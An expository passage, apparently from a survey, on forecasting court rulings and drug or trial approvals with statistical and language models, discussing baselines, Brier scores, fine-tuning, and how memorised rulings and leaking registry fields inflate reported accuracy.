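Citations to precedent were the best predictors. Briefs that cited cases popular with other briefs tended to win, while those that relied on unusual cases tended to lose. The most predictive model linked briefs that cited the same cases and estimated a brief's chances from the results of the briefs linked to it. Style was less predictive. Average sentence length did not help to predict the ruling, and words such as "clearly" and "obviously", which writing teachers discourage, had a weak positive association with winning.

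Tippett and colleagues suggest that good lawyering may consist largely of good legal research. They worry that this favours clients who can pay for databases and many hours of work. They propose a free tool that would show any litigant which citations appear in winning briefs.

The results do not show that better research causes wins, because a party with a strong case has more helpful precedents to cite, and each type of claim has its own standard citations. The citations may reflect the strength of the case more than the skill of the lawyer. If so, adding such citations to a weak brief would not help much. Separating the effects of case strength and skill would require comparing briefs of different quality on the same dispute, or giving the tool to some litigants at random.

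### Lower-court decisions

A lower court's judgment is legitimate input for forecasting the appeal because it exists before the appeal is decided. It gives a careful account of the facts and the law but omits the arguments that the parties will make on appeal. Researchers can use this method only in countries that publish decisions at both levels, as Denmark does for cases that reach its Supreme Court.

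Waltl, Bonczek and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting the Outcome of Appeal Decisions in Germany's Tax Law*, reported F1 scores between 0.53 and 0.58. They started with 44,285 tax law documents from 1945 to 2016, selected 5,990 that belonged to appeal decisions, and described each case with 11 features. Medvedeva and McBride cite the result as 57 per cent.

Jacob de Menezes-Neto and Clementino used far more data, over 765,000 cases from a federal appeals court in Brazil, to predict whether the court would reverse the decision below. Medvedeva and McBride report a Matthews correlation of 0.37, which would correspond to about 69 per cent accuracy under the same assumptions as before. All the models beat 22 highly skilled experts. Semo and colleagues suggest that a general model may have an advantage over specialists when cases vary widely, which could apply to both their study and the Brazilian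 one.

### Predicting the facts first

Before a trial, the parties have their evidence but do not know which version of events the judge will accept. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Fact Prediction*, propose to forecast this first. If C stands for the plaintiff's claims and Z for the list of evidence, one system predicts the facts that the court will find, f(C, Z). Another uses those facts to predict the ruling:

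Predicted ruling = g(C, f(C, Z))

In one of their cases, a landlord sued a restaurant for unpaid rent. The restaurant submitted a closure notice and chat messages to show that it had left on 31 May 2023, while the landlord said it was still there on 7 July. The court found that the restaurant had not left by 7 July and owed rent for June. A system that reads only the evidence has to resolve that conflict before it can predict who owes what.

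The researchers tested language models on 657 Chinese civil cases of ten types, including unpaid wages, inheritance and injuries. The models predicted whether the court would fully support, partly support or reject each claim. The table shows the average accuracy of four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. Predicting full support for every claim would be right 38.7 per cent of the time.

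| Input to the models | All cases | Defendant submitted evidence | Defendant submitted none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims and evidence | 46.7% | 43.6% | 51.6% |
| Claims, evidence and predicted facts | 48.2% | 44.1% | 54.4% |
| Claims and the court's own facts | 50.5% | 45.9% | 57.5% |

Liu and colleagues say that predicting the facts first closes 38.5 per cent of the gap in scores between forecasts made from the evidence and those made from the court's facts. The gap is under four points, so the gain is only 1.4 points. Most of the gain came from cases in which the defendant submitted no evidence, where there is less conflict to resolve. Two smaller models with extra legal training did worse than always predicting full support.

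The order of the evidence also affected the models' predictions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that the plaintiff would lose every claim in 2 per cent of cases when the plaintiff's evidence came last, and in 18 per cent when the defendant's came last.

The researchers extracted the evidence lists from the judgments, so the test was not a true forecast. Judges had already summarised each item, and the researchers dropped cases whose descriptions were too vague. A litigant would have the original contracts and messages, which contain more detail but also more irrelevant material. A proper test would use the evidence as the parties filed it.

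### Each score against its baseline

The baselines in these tests run from 39 to 67 per cent, so the last column of the table shows how many of the simple rule's errors each model removed:

Errors removed = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

| Input | Accuracy | Always predicting the most common outcome | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicated cases, 2018 | 68% | 59.5% | 21% |
| Communicated cases, 2019 | 67% | 57.6% | 22% |
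| Communicated cases, 2020 | 65% | 67.2% | −7% |
| American class action complaints | 66.8% | 50.8% | 33% |
| Filings in American civil lawsuits | 61% | 45% | 29% |
| Chinese evidence lists, with predicted facts | 48.2% | 38.7% | 15% |

The civil lawsuits provide the strongest evidence of skill, because Lera and colleagues tested on later cases and included settlement as an outcome. The class action result is slightly better but comes from a random split. The Matthews correlations of 0.48 for the American briefs and 0.37 for the Brazilian appeals are both evidence of real skill, but they can't be compared directly with the results in the table.

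JURI SAYS probably had some skill too. If its cases had the same mix of outcomes as the 2018 and 2019 test sets, always predicting a violation would have been right about 60 per cent of the time, 15 points below its reported accuracy. Medvedeva and McBride's survey gives scores without baselines for the models that forecast German appeals and American motions, so it is unclear whether those models had any skill.

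## Language models as forecasters of courts

Models that count phrases or sort coded variables use only a small part of the information in a brief. Large language models such as GPT and Claude can process whole case files and have also learned a great deal about judges from their training data. Researchers use them to forecast rulings in two ways.

Researchers can fine-tune a language model by training it further on past cases, each paired with a judge's vote. This requires thousands of votes and a model whose parameters they can change. They can also prompt a model without changing it, by giving it the documents from one case and asking who will win. Anyone can do this in minutes with the strongest commercial models, but those models may already have learned the ruling they are supposed to forecast.

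### A model fine-tuned on 14 terms

Stiglitz started from Meta's Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters that anyone can download and modify. He trained it on about 8,500 votes from the Supreme Court's 2010 to 2023 terms and tested it on the 2024 term.

Whole briefs contain much that is irrelevant to the outcome, and a model trained on them can learn peculiarities of the training cases. Stiglitz therefore used other leading language models to condense the lower court's decision, the briefs and the argument transcript into one structured summary per case. The summary covers the legal issue, the consequences of adopting one rule over another, and the oral argument, including how often each justice questioned each side and who interrupted whom. It leaves out news commentary and the date of the ruling, so the model can forecast the outcome as soon as the argument ends.

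Adjusting all 70 billion parameters to fit 8,500 votes would be slow and could lead the model to memorise them. Stiglitz used low-rank adaptation, which keeps each of the model's large tables of parameters, W, and adds a correction made from two much smaller tables:

New parameters = W + B × A

If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it holds 64 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold 256,000, and training changes only those. Training took three to four hours on one graphics processor.

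For each vote, training reduces the cross-entropy loss, where p is the model's probability of a vote to reverse and o is 1 if the justice did so and 0 otherwise:

Loss = −[o × ln(p) + (1 − o) × ln(1 − p)]

A 90 per cent forecast that a justice will vote to reverse receives a penalty of 0.11 if the justice does so and 2.30 if the justice votes to affirm. Because the penalty for confident errors is so large, the model does best by giving probabilities that match how often justices vote each way.

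The model separately estimates the probability that each justice will vote to reverse. To forecast the case, a simulation draws nine votes at random using these probabilities, repeats this many times and counts how often a majority votes to reverse. If every justice had a 65 per cent chance of voting to reverse, the case would have an 83 per cent chance of reversal. This treats the votes as independent, but justices discuss cases and often move together, which would bring the true chance closer to 65 per cent. The simulation could therefore make the model overconfident about cases, but in the test term the model was right whenever it was at least 75 per cent confident of a case outcome.

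### Testing the headline

The model correctly predicted 82 per cent of case outcomes, against 76 per cent for the FantasySCOTUS crowd. The table compares the model with the rule of always predicting reversal and with a version Stiglitz trained without information from oral argument.

| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes right | Cases right | Cases in which it forecast "affirm" | "Affirm" forecasts that were right |
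|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 41 of 56 | 0 | – |
| Full model | 74% | 46 of 56 | 9 | 7 |
| Model without oral argument | 70% | 40 of 56 | 7 | 3 |

The full model differed from the simple rule in only nine cases. It gained a case on the rule in seven of them and lost one in two, so its lead of five cases rests on those nine. A one-sided sign test measures how easily luck could produce this. If each of the nine were equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least seven going the model's way would be

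(36 + 9 + 1) / 2⁹ = 46 / 512 = 9 per cent

where 36, 9 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get seven, eight or nine right. Researchers usually want a figure below 5 per cent, so the term does not establish that the model is more accurate than the rule.

The model clearly has some skill at picking out affirmances. The Court affirmed in only 15 of the 56 cases, and a forecaster who picked nine cases at random would find seven or more of the affirmances less than once in a thousand tries. It is unclear whether the model is reliable enough to beat a rule that is already right 73 per cent of the time.

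A larger sample could show fairly soon whether the model forecasts better than the rule, provided the model is as good as it looks. If it keeps departing from the rule in about nine cases a term and is right in 78 per cent of them, two terms would give it about an 80 per cent chance of passing the sign test at the 5 per cent level. If it is really right in only 65 per cent of its departures, it would need about 70 of them, or nearly eight terms, for a similar chance, and the Court's membership would probably change before then.

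The model's probabilities are better evidence than the case count. Its Brier score on votes was 0.17. Stiglitz compares this with 0.35, the score for predicting reversal with certainty every time, but a constant 65 per cent forecast of reversal is harder to beat and would have scored 0.23. On cases, the model scored 0.16, against 0.20 for a constant forecast of 73 per cent. Its vote forecasts were fairly well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of about 6 percentage points.

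Much of the model's skill comes from the oral argument transcript. Without it, the model got one fewer case right than the simple rule, and only three of its seven forecasts of "affirm" were correct. When the case summary gave only weak clues, the model predicted reversal, the Court's usual decision. A party deciding whether to petition the Court, or a lawyer writing a brief, has no transcript, so the 82 per cent score does not apply to them.

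Adding the oral argument transcript raised forecast accuracy by ten points or more for Justices Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch, but hardly at all for Justices Alito, Thomas, Barrett and Kavanaugh. For Gorsuch it rose from about 55 to 70 per cent, which suggests that a forecaster can learn little about his vote from the written record alone. Without the transcript, Sotomayor and Jackson were about as predictable as their colleagues, so their questions may reveal more of what they think.

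### Which votes the model missed

Forecasts were right 86 per cent of the time for Sotomayor and Jackson, and 77 per cent for Roberts. The lowest scores were 67 per cent for Alito and 70 per cent for Thomas, Barrett and Gorsuch. If ideology alone decided votes, the most conservative justices should have been as easy to forecast as the most liberal ones. But each score is based on only about 56 votes, so differences of a few points mean little.

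Two cases illustrate the errors on Alito and Thomas. In *Thompson v. United States*, the Court had to decide whether a law against false statements to a bank regulator also covered statements that were misleading but not false. The model forecast that both justices would uphold the conviction, but they voted to reverse, possibly because they usually follow the literal text of a statute. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, on a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, the model forecast that both would vote against the law. Both voted to uphold it, although conservative justices have often used free-speech rights to strike down regulation.

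The model was right in 11 of 12 cases on judicial power and all eight on civil rights, but in only six of ten on criminal procedure. In 2002, by contrast, the decision trees did worse than legal experts on judicial power. The model did best on cases decided in June, when many of the Court's most controversial rulings appear, and got 90 per cent of them right. Many of those June cases split the justices along familiar lines.

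The hardest rulings to forecast were affirmances without an ideological pattern. The model identified only one of six unanimous affirmances and neither of two 5–4 affirmances. Human forecasters have similar trouble. Kirill Muzyka, who won FantasySCOTUS that term, told The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) that technical statutory cases were harder than prominent constitutional ones, because the justices often arrive without firm views and the argument can change their minds.

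### Memorised rulings and lookahead

A language model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends. If a court ruled before that date, the training data may include the opinion and years of commentary on it, and the model can recall the result instead of forecasting it. Researchers call this memorisation.

Lookahead is a less obvious problem. Suppose a model trained on text from 2024 is given the briefs in the 2022 case that overturned the constitutional right to abortion. Even if the model did not recall the ruling, it would have learned that many American states banned abortion soon afterwards. An instruction to ignore later events does not remove what the model learned about them from its parameters.

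An experiment on Supreme Court cases shows how large the effect may be. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, gave ten recent models only a short summary of the facts and a yes-or-no legal question from each of 110 non-unanimous cases, the latest decided in June 2025. The models gave the same answer as the Court 91 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 97 per cent of the time. Stiglitz's model scored 82 per cent with much more information about each case, in a term when many rulings were unanimous and so should have been easier to predict.

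Memorisation is the most likely explanation. Within each model family, the stronger version matched the Court more often. This would happen if stronger models memorise more, but they may also be better at law. The wording of the summaries and questions may also have helped.

In the second half of the experiment, Zheng and colleagues described a justice's legal philosophy without naming the justice, and asked how that justice would answer. The models were right 83 per cent of the time when the justice had been in the majority but only 41 per cent of the time when the justice had dissented, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The models seem to have been biased towards the answer that the Court had actually given.

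It does not take many remembered rulings to create an impressive score. If a model recalls a share m of the rulings and forecasts the rest with accuracy a, its measured accuracy is

Measured accuracy = m + (1 − m) × a

At a court that reverses 73 per cent of the time, a model that remembered a third of the rulings and forecast reversal in every other case would be right 82 per cent of the time. A reader could not tell from that score alone whether the model was remembering rulings or forecasting them with skill.

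Tests on older terms are hard to interpret because the rulings may be in a model's training data. Haim and colleagues, in *LLMs as Court SuperForecasters?* (2026), prompted several general models to forecast the 2023 term. According to Stiglitz, the models were right in 76 to 82 per cent of cases, slightly below the human crowd. The Court had decided all of those cases by the summer of 2024, so the result is evidence of forecasting skill only for models that had a training cutoff before the rulings and could not search the internet.

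Stiglitz's own test is safer, because Meta gives December 2023 as the cutoff for Llama 3.1, ten months before the 2024 term began. If one of the models that wrote the case summaries had learned how a case ended, though, its account of what was at stake might have favoured the winner. The version without oral argument used summaries from the same process and did no better than always predicting reversal, which is some evidence that rulings did not leak into the summaries on a large scale.

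Memorisation is also a problem when testing models on European Court of Human Rights cases. For *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) collected 30 freedom-of-expression cases published from April 2025 onwards. They chose recent cases because earlier experiments had shown that models memorise rulings, especially famous ones. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 whether the Court had found a violation in each case. The model's knowledge cutoff was 31 August 2025, so it could still have learned some of the rulings.

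The researchers tested GPT-5.4 with three sets of instructions on 22 of the cases. With only basic guidance, it was right in 18. With either a legal expert's step-by-step method or the Court's own guide to the relevant case law, it was right in 17, the same as always answering "violation". Three law students rated the model's analysis as more thorough when it had the expert's method, at 4.45 out of 5 against 3.95, but it made one more mistake. A difference of one case is too small to show that better reasoning hurts accuracy, but it fits the researchers' warning that a correct forecast is weak evidence of good reasoning.

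Even these modest scores come from an easier task than forecasting. The facts came from finished judgments, in which the facts and relevant national law average about 5,000 words. The model also received a list of the precedents the Court had cited in its reasoning, and such a list can suggest how the Court ruled. A lawyer with a pending case has neither the finished judgment nor the list.

### The 2025 term, forecast by models that predate it

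Researchers can rule out memorisation by testing a model on rulings issued after its training cutoff. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the Supreme Court's 2025 term. All four models came out before the term opened on 6 October 2025, so their training data could not have included the rulings.

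Stillwell and Harrington found that the models forecast some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but that standard accuracy measures overstated the models' ability. Much of their accuracy on individual votes reflected the usual split between the Court's six conservatives and three liberals. The models also forecast too many divided rulings, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court resolved on narrow technical grounds.

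A forecaster can score well on votes without analysing a case. Suppose it always forecasts that the six conservatives will vote to reverse and the three liberals to affirm. If the Court splits that way, it gets all nine votes and the outcome right. If the Court reverses unanimously, it still gets the outcome and six of the nine votes (67 per cent) right.

In *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*, Sarah Isgur, a legal journalist who edits SCOTUSblog, describes finding the same pattern in an earlier term. She gave a popular AI model the briefs from every case in the 2024 term. It forecast a unanimous ruling in 21 per cent of cases and a 6–3 ruling in 42 per cent, but 42 per cent were unanimous and 15 per cent were 6–3. Isgur blames the press for increasingly describing the justices in party-political terms, and concludes that language models are bad at forecasting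 the Court. Her figures show that the model was bad at forecasting how divided the justices would be, but not how often it named the wrong winner.

Fine-tuning seems to produce a different error from prompting. Stiglitz's model was fine-tuned on thousands of actual votes, and in doubtful cases it relied on how often the Court reverses. A prompted model draws on what people have written about the Court, and people write most about the cases that divide it. Giving a prompted model the Court's record of unanimous rulings might correct part of the resulting bias.

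The Economist's SCOTUSbot builds a "digital twin" of each Supreme Court justice from his or her votes, speeches and writings, then uses the nine twins to forecast a case, according to the magazine's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* (2026). The magazine publishes the forecasts before the rulings, so readers can check them.

| Case | SCOTUSbot's forecast | Justices who ruled against the president |
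|---|---|---|
| *Trump v. Barbara*, on birthright citizenship | April 2026, from the briefs: president loses 5–4 or 6–3. May 2026, after argument: loses 8–1 | 6 |
| *Trump v. Cook*, on dismissing a governor of the Federal Reserve | May 2026: president loses 7–2 or 6–3 | 5 |

The April forecast comes from The Economist's *Our prediction for how SCOTUS will rule on birthright citizenship* (2026), and the final line-ups from Wake Up To Politics' *Trump's Three Biggest Miscalculations*. SCOTUSbot correctly predicted the losing side in both cases but overestimated the size of the majority in *Cook*. In *Barbara*, its forecast from the briefs alone was closer to the result than its forecast after argument, whereas in Stiglitz's test the forecasts made after argument were closer on average.

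The loser in *Barbara* was not hard to predict. Feldman notes that the Washington Post had described the administration's chances as extremely low before the argument. A better test would compare the bot's forecasts with people's forecasts made on the same dates for the same cases. *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* (2025) describes such a test, which the forecasting site Good Judgment Open set up with The Economist for the 2025 term and opened to anyone. The contest covered only selected prominent cases, so even a clear winner might do worse on the technical disputes that both people and models find hard to predict.

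In April 2026 Justice Sotomayor told law students in Alabama that AI's success at forecasting the Court showed the justices were far too predictable, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings ‘shows we’re way too predictable’*. As an example of that success, the newspaper cited the random forest tested on two centuries of votes, which had only narrowly beaten a simple rule.

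### Three forecasts of *Chatrie*

The clearest small example of a dated forecast concerns *Chatrie v. United States*. Police obtained Google's location data for phones near a bank robbery, which was used to find and convict Okello Chatrie. On 17 June 2026, before the ruling, National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* published forecasts from three commercial legal tools: Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, Harvey, and LexisNexis's Protégé.

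The experimenters gave each tool the same five documents: the petition asking the Court to take the case, the two sides' main briefs, the first volume of the case record, and the argument transcript. They used a single prompt to tell the tool to act as the justices, forecast and explain each vote, write a majority opinion, and rate its confidence as high, medium or low. They published early because the opinion and commentary on it would soon enter the databases that such tools can search.

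All three tools forecast that the Court would reverse the lower court, which had upheld the conviction. Two forecast a 5–4 vote and the third a 7–2 vote, with Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett joining the majority. The Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining the records was a search. None of the tools forecast that margin, but all three, unlike the Associated Press report on the argument, forecast that a majority would be troubled by how the police got the data.

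The vote on the search question only partly matches the tools' forecast of a reversal, because a finding that the police conducted a search does not settle whether Chatrie wins. A court can find a search unlawful and still admit the evidence if the police relied on a warrant in good faith. Of the 16 lower-court judges who considered suppressing the evidence, 15 declined, for various reasons.

Even a perfect match would be weak evidence of accuracy, because always predicting reversal would also have produced three forecasts of "reverse". The tools may run on similar underlying models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent experts. National Law Review acknowledges that one case, one prompt and one run per tool cannot establish accuracy.

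The prompt also mixes judging with forecasting. A tool that acts as a judge works out what the law requires, while a forecaster has to expect judges to depart from it at times. In *Judge AI* (2026), for example, a language model that decided cases from an earlier experiment followed precedent more closely than the human judges had. A forecasting prompt could ask for the probability that each justice votes to reverse. Unlike ratings of "high" or "medium" confidence, these probabilities could be evaluated with a Brier score.

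### Building a record for courts

In fields other than law, researchers already keep continuous records of dated forecasts. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced ForecastBench, which collects new questions every day from nine sources, including prediction markets. Models and people answer before anyone knows the outcomes, so a model cannot have memorised them. A public leaderboard changes as outcomes become known.

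These records show rapid progress. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025), the best models beat the general crowd's Brier score on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, but did significantly worse than superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that by November 2026, AI forecasters equalled or beat the best people on standard questions. Most of the leading AI forecasters were specialised systems, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind.

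The models that Stillwell and Harrington tested were already a year old by then, so their results probably understate what the latest models could do. It is unclear how much better the latest models are at forecasting courts, which differ from the usual subjects of forecasting contests. Lawyers also tend to ask conditional questions, such as how likely a client is to win if they appeal. Alexander writes that in a test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told him that the systems had since improved but still trailed the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

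Stiglitz has posted forecasts for the 2025 term in a public research log, so later adjustments to the model cannot affect the check. But the Court produced only 56 signed decisions from the cases argued that term, according to Feldman. Developers release new models every few months, each with a later training cutoff, so the strongest model available usually has the fewest decided cases suitable for testing it. Pooling results from several models would help only if the models make similar errors.

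Stiglitz proposes extending his method to the federal appeals courts, which decide far more cases than the Supreme Court and have less freedom to depart from precedent. A few months of dated forecasts there could give a clearer answer than several Supreme Court terms. The models would have less information about each judge, however, because the public record of how individual judges vote, question and reason is much thinner below the Supreme Court, as National Law Review points out.

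## Forecasts of drug approvals, patents and other regulatory decisions

Forecasters of the US Supreme Court get only about 60 new decisions a year to test their forecasts on. Regulators decide far more cases. *The Harvard USPTO Patent Dataset* (2022) covers 4,518,263 applications filed with the US Patent and Trademark Office between 2004 and 2018. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 counts 3,691 actions with a target date on submissions the agency had received the year before.

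Regulators' files are also more uniform than lawsuits. Every new drug application must cover the same subjects, including chemistry, pharmacology and clinical results. The FDA works to published deadlines, and it met all ten of its review goals for fiscal year 2024. Forecasters therefore usually know when a decision is due, unlike at the Supreme Court.

An applicant who expects a refusal can often withdraw first, and the official count may then leave the case out. The FDA, for example, takes up to 60 days to check that a new application is complete enough to review. In its *FY 2026 Real Time Report*, the count of new drug applications for the last quarter of 2025 later fell by two, because one company withdrew its application during those 60 days and the FDA refused to accept another for review.

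Suppose 100 companies apply to a regulator, which approves 70 applications and refuses 15, while 15 companies withdraw. The approval rate is 82 per cent among decided cases but 70 per cent among all applicants. A model trained only on decided cases would therefore overestimate the chance of approval for a company that is about to apply.

### What the FDA decides, and when

Companies usually test a new drug in three phases. Phase 1 mainly checks safety in a small group, phase 2 looks for early evidence that the drug works, and phase 3 tests it in a larger group, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. If the results are good enough, the company applies for approval.

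A drug that has reached phase 2 is much less likely to be approved than one for which a company has filed an application, because most of the drugs that do not work drop out before filing. Siah, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting drug approvals*, tested models on 1,998 pairs of a drug and a disease that had reached phase 2, and only 9.3 per cent ended in approval. In the first round of review, the FDA approved 68 per cent of the standard applications filed in fiscal year 2024 and 76 per cent of those with priority status, according to preliminary agency figures.

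Forecasting whether a drug works is a different task from forecasting how the regulator will rule on a filed application. A company deciding whether to pay for a phase 3 trial mainly needs to know whether the drug works. By the time the FDA is about to rule, the trial results are in, but the agency may not accept them or may find fault with something else, such as manufacturing.

The baselines also differ between drugs that have finished phase 2 and filed applications. Always predicting failure after phase 2 would have been right 91 per cent of the time in Siah and colleagues' test. For filed applications, the simple rule is to predict approval. In 2025 the FDA's drug centre approved 46 novel drugs and, according to the FDA, issued 19 refusals for 18 novel drugs, so this rule would have been right for 71 per cent of those decisions.

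RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that 85 per cent of the novel drugs approved in 2025 passed in the first round of review. This figure leaves out every drug that the FDA turned down and did not later approve, so it is not the chance that an application will pass.

The FDA often approves a product after first refusing it in what the agency calls a complete response letter. RSM, a consultancy, reviewed 300 of these letters and found that the FDA had later approved 219 of the products. The agency only began publishing the letters in 2025, and the published ones may not be typical. Even so, a forecaster has to specify whether "approved" means approved by the deadline or eventually.

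### Predicting approval from trial records

Lo, Siah and Wong (2017), in *Machine Learning with Statistical Imputation for Predicting Drug Approvals*, used data from 2003 to 2015 on several thousand drug-disease pairs, with more than 140 features for each. The most useful features were the trial's outcome and status, how fast it enrolled patients, how long it took, whether regulators had already approved the drug for another disease, and the sponsor's record with other drugs.

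Many records were incomplete. Researchers usually delete such records, but companies may report less about drugs they have abandoned. Suppose 10 of 100 drugs win approval, and the records are complete for 9 of those 10 but for only 45 of the 90 failures. Deleting the incomplete records would raise the apparent approval rate from 10 per cent to 17 per cent (9 of 54) and remove half of the failures from the model's training data.

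Lo and colleagues instead used imputation, which estimates each missing value from the available data. For example, a missing trial length might be estimated from the lengths of similar trials. MIT Sloan's *Using data science to forecast clinical trial outcomes* (2019) explains that this avoids the distortion that deletion causes, and Lo and colleagues found that it produced better forecasts.

The model's reported AUC, a ranking score on which 0.5 is no better than guessing, was 0.78 for forecasts of approval from phase 2 data and 0.81 from phase 3 data. *Machine-learning models for predicting drug approvals and clinical-phase transitions* (Siah, 2017), the thesis behind this work, also reports an AUC of 0.74 for forecasts of whether a drug moves from phase 2 to phase 3.

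AUC does not depend on how common approvals are, so it doesn't measure how many approvals a model would find in practice. *Identifying and Mitigating Potential Biases in Predicting Drug Approvals* used data from the same commercial supplier to forecast final outcomes from phase 2 results. An ordinary neural network found 15 per cent of the drugs that later won approval, while a version that corrected for imbalances in the data found 60 per cent.

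Siah and colleagues extended the original study through a competition at the drug company Novartis, in which more than 50 teams submitted about 3,000 models. The teams trained their models on drugs that had succeeded or failed before 2016 and forecast the outcomes of later ones, a proper temporal split. The two best teams reached AUCs of 0.88 and 0.84, compared with 0.78 for the model of Lo and colleagues retrained on the same data.

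Part of that improvement would be no use to a company. The data ended in early 2019, and drugs fail faster than they win approval, so only 1.8 per cent of cases with a trial completed after 2018 were approvals and the rest were failures. Both winning teams noticed this and lowered their forecasts for those trials, which the top team capped at 10 per cent. This improved their scores because of when the data ended, and it would not help forecast the outcome for a drug still in development.

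Some inputs also reflected the outcome indirectly. A company that has decided to drop a drug may stop its trial early or never apply for an international nonproprietary name, the official generic name a drug needs before it goes on sale. Both strongly predicted failure in the winning model. Siah and colleagues acknowledge that not all such information would be available to someone making the decision. The same doubt applies to the original study, in which trial status was among the most useful features.

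As with courts, what counts as leakage depends on when the user needs the forecast. A company deciding whether to start phase 3 can use the number of patients in the phase 2 trial, because that trial is over. Using that number in a forecast made before the first patient enrolled would be leakage.

Siah and colleagues found little sign that teams had tailored their models to the test data, because each team's score during the competition was close to its final score. But the final score covered all the test cases, including the half on which teams had received feedback, so the two scores would tend to agree even if some tailoring had occurred.

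The label "approved" means registration or launch in at least one country, so these models do not forecast FDA decisions in particular.

### Trial outcomes and leaking registries

Many later studies forecast the outcomes of clinical trials instead of approvals. Each trial gives a dated result, and companies register thousands of trials in public databases. *Language Interaction Network for Clinical Trial Approval Estimation* (2024) combines information about a drug's molecule with the text of the trial protocol, while most earlier models relied on hand-coded features. By 2025, the TrialBench benchmark collection offered 23 datasets for eight prediction tasks.

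*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) tested how far such scores can be trusted by asking four language models whether 675 phase 3 cancer trials had run to completion. Of these trials, 75 per cent had. A completed trial may still have found that the drug did not work, and trials often stop early for reasons other than lack of efficacy. Among 434 trials in the wider dataset that had stopped early, only 16 per cent gave lack of efficacy as the reason, while 28 per cent had trouble enrolling patients.

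The enrolment field in the public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, turned out to reveal a trial's outcome. It gives the planned number of patients before a trial starts and the actual number once it ends. The actual number is small if the trial stopped early, with a median of 96 patients for stopped trials and 296 for completed ones. The registry keeps every earlier version of each record, so Fezzi could compare the two numbers. Actual enrolment divided by planned enrolment ranked the trials with an AUC of 0.76, while planned enrolment alone did no better than chance.

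| Forecaster | Full record | Without enrolment | Trials that ended from December 2025, without enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The decision trees lost most of their skill when Fezzi removed enrolment, but the language models lost only 0.02 to 0.05 in AUC because they recognised the trials. Given only the design of each trial, Claude returned the exact eight-digit registry number for 69 per cent of them. When the prompt contained only the registry number and title, every model's AUC was within 0.02 of its result from the whole record without enrolment.

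The last column comes from 136 trials whose status became final after GPT-5.5's knowledge cutoff. Fezzi gave the models the last version of each record from before its status became final. Scores fell sharply, and those of Gemini and DeepSeek were no longer clearly better than chance. Memory may not explain the whole drop, because the later trials differed from the earlier ones. Many of the later trials had run for a long time, and 27 had finished collecting their main data before 2024.

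Fezzi also checked whether Claude led GPT-5.5 because it had memorized trial outcomes. Claude's training data ran to June 2026, so it might have included the outcomes of 93 of the 136 trials. Claude's lead was only 0.01 on those 93 trials and 0.24 on the other 43, whose outcomes could not have been in either model's training data. Memorization would be expected to produce the opposite pattern, although only nine of the 43 trials had stopped early.

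Some high rankings also came with poor probabilities. DeepSeek gave a probability of exactly 0 or 100 per cent for 85 per cent of the trials. Its Brier score on the full record was 0.22, worse than the 0.19 from giving every trial the same 75 per cent chance. Fezzi knows of no earlier study of trial outcomes that reported a Brier score, so similar problems in earlier work could have gone unnoticed.

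*CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent leakage by accepting forecasts four times a year and scoring them on trials whose results appear afterwards. Official registries can lag years behind the first report of a result, so the researchers use language models to search journals, press releases, blogs and financial reports, and remove trials whose results have already appeared. They checked 50 of the remaining trials by hand, for up to four hours each, and the only possible leak they found was a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn.

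The platform's questions are about specific results, such as whether patients on the new drug will do significantly better than those on a placebo. The researchers first tested models from 2025 on two past rounds, using balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each possible answer. Giving the same answer to every yes-or-no question therefore scores 50 per cent.

In the second round, the best language model scored 74 per cent at forecasting whether a treatment would beat its comparator, and a small neural network trained on registry data scored 68 per cent. The neural network did better at forecasting whether a trial would meet its stated goal, again scoring 68 per cent, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 58 per cent. Giving the models the results of about 15 similar past trials helped in some cases, but the gains were mostly small.

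Wang and colleagues also illustrate contamination with Opus 4.5, whose knowledge cutoff fell after the first round. It scored 80 per cent on the trial-goal questions in that round and 58 per cent in the second. But the score of GPT-5, whose training ended before the first round, fell almost as far, from 78 to 58 per cent. Harder questions in the second round therefore probably explain most of the drop, so the comparison is weak evidence of contamination, though the risk is real.

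Fuerte, Kim and colleagues took no such precautions in *Use Artificial Intelligence to Predict Regulatory Approval* and reported a much higher score. They gave language models the published papers on 208 phase 3 cancer trials, 79 of which were associated with an FDA approval. The best model identified all 79 and correctly rejected 92 per cent of the others, for an accuracy of about 95 per cent. Always predicting "not approved" would have been right 62 per cent of the time.

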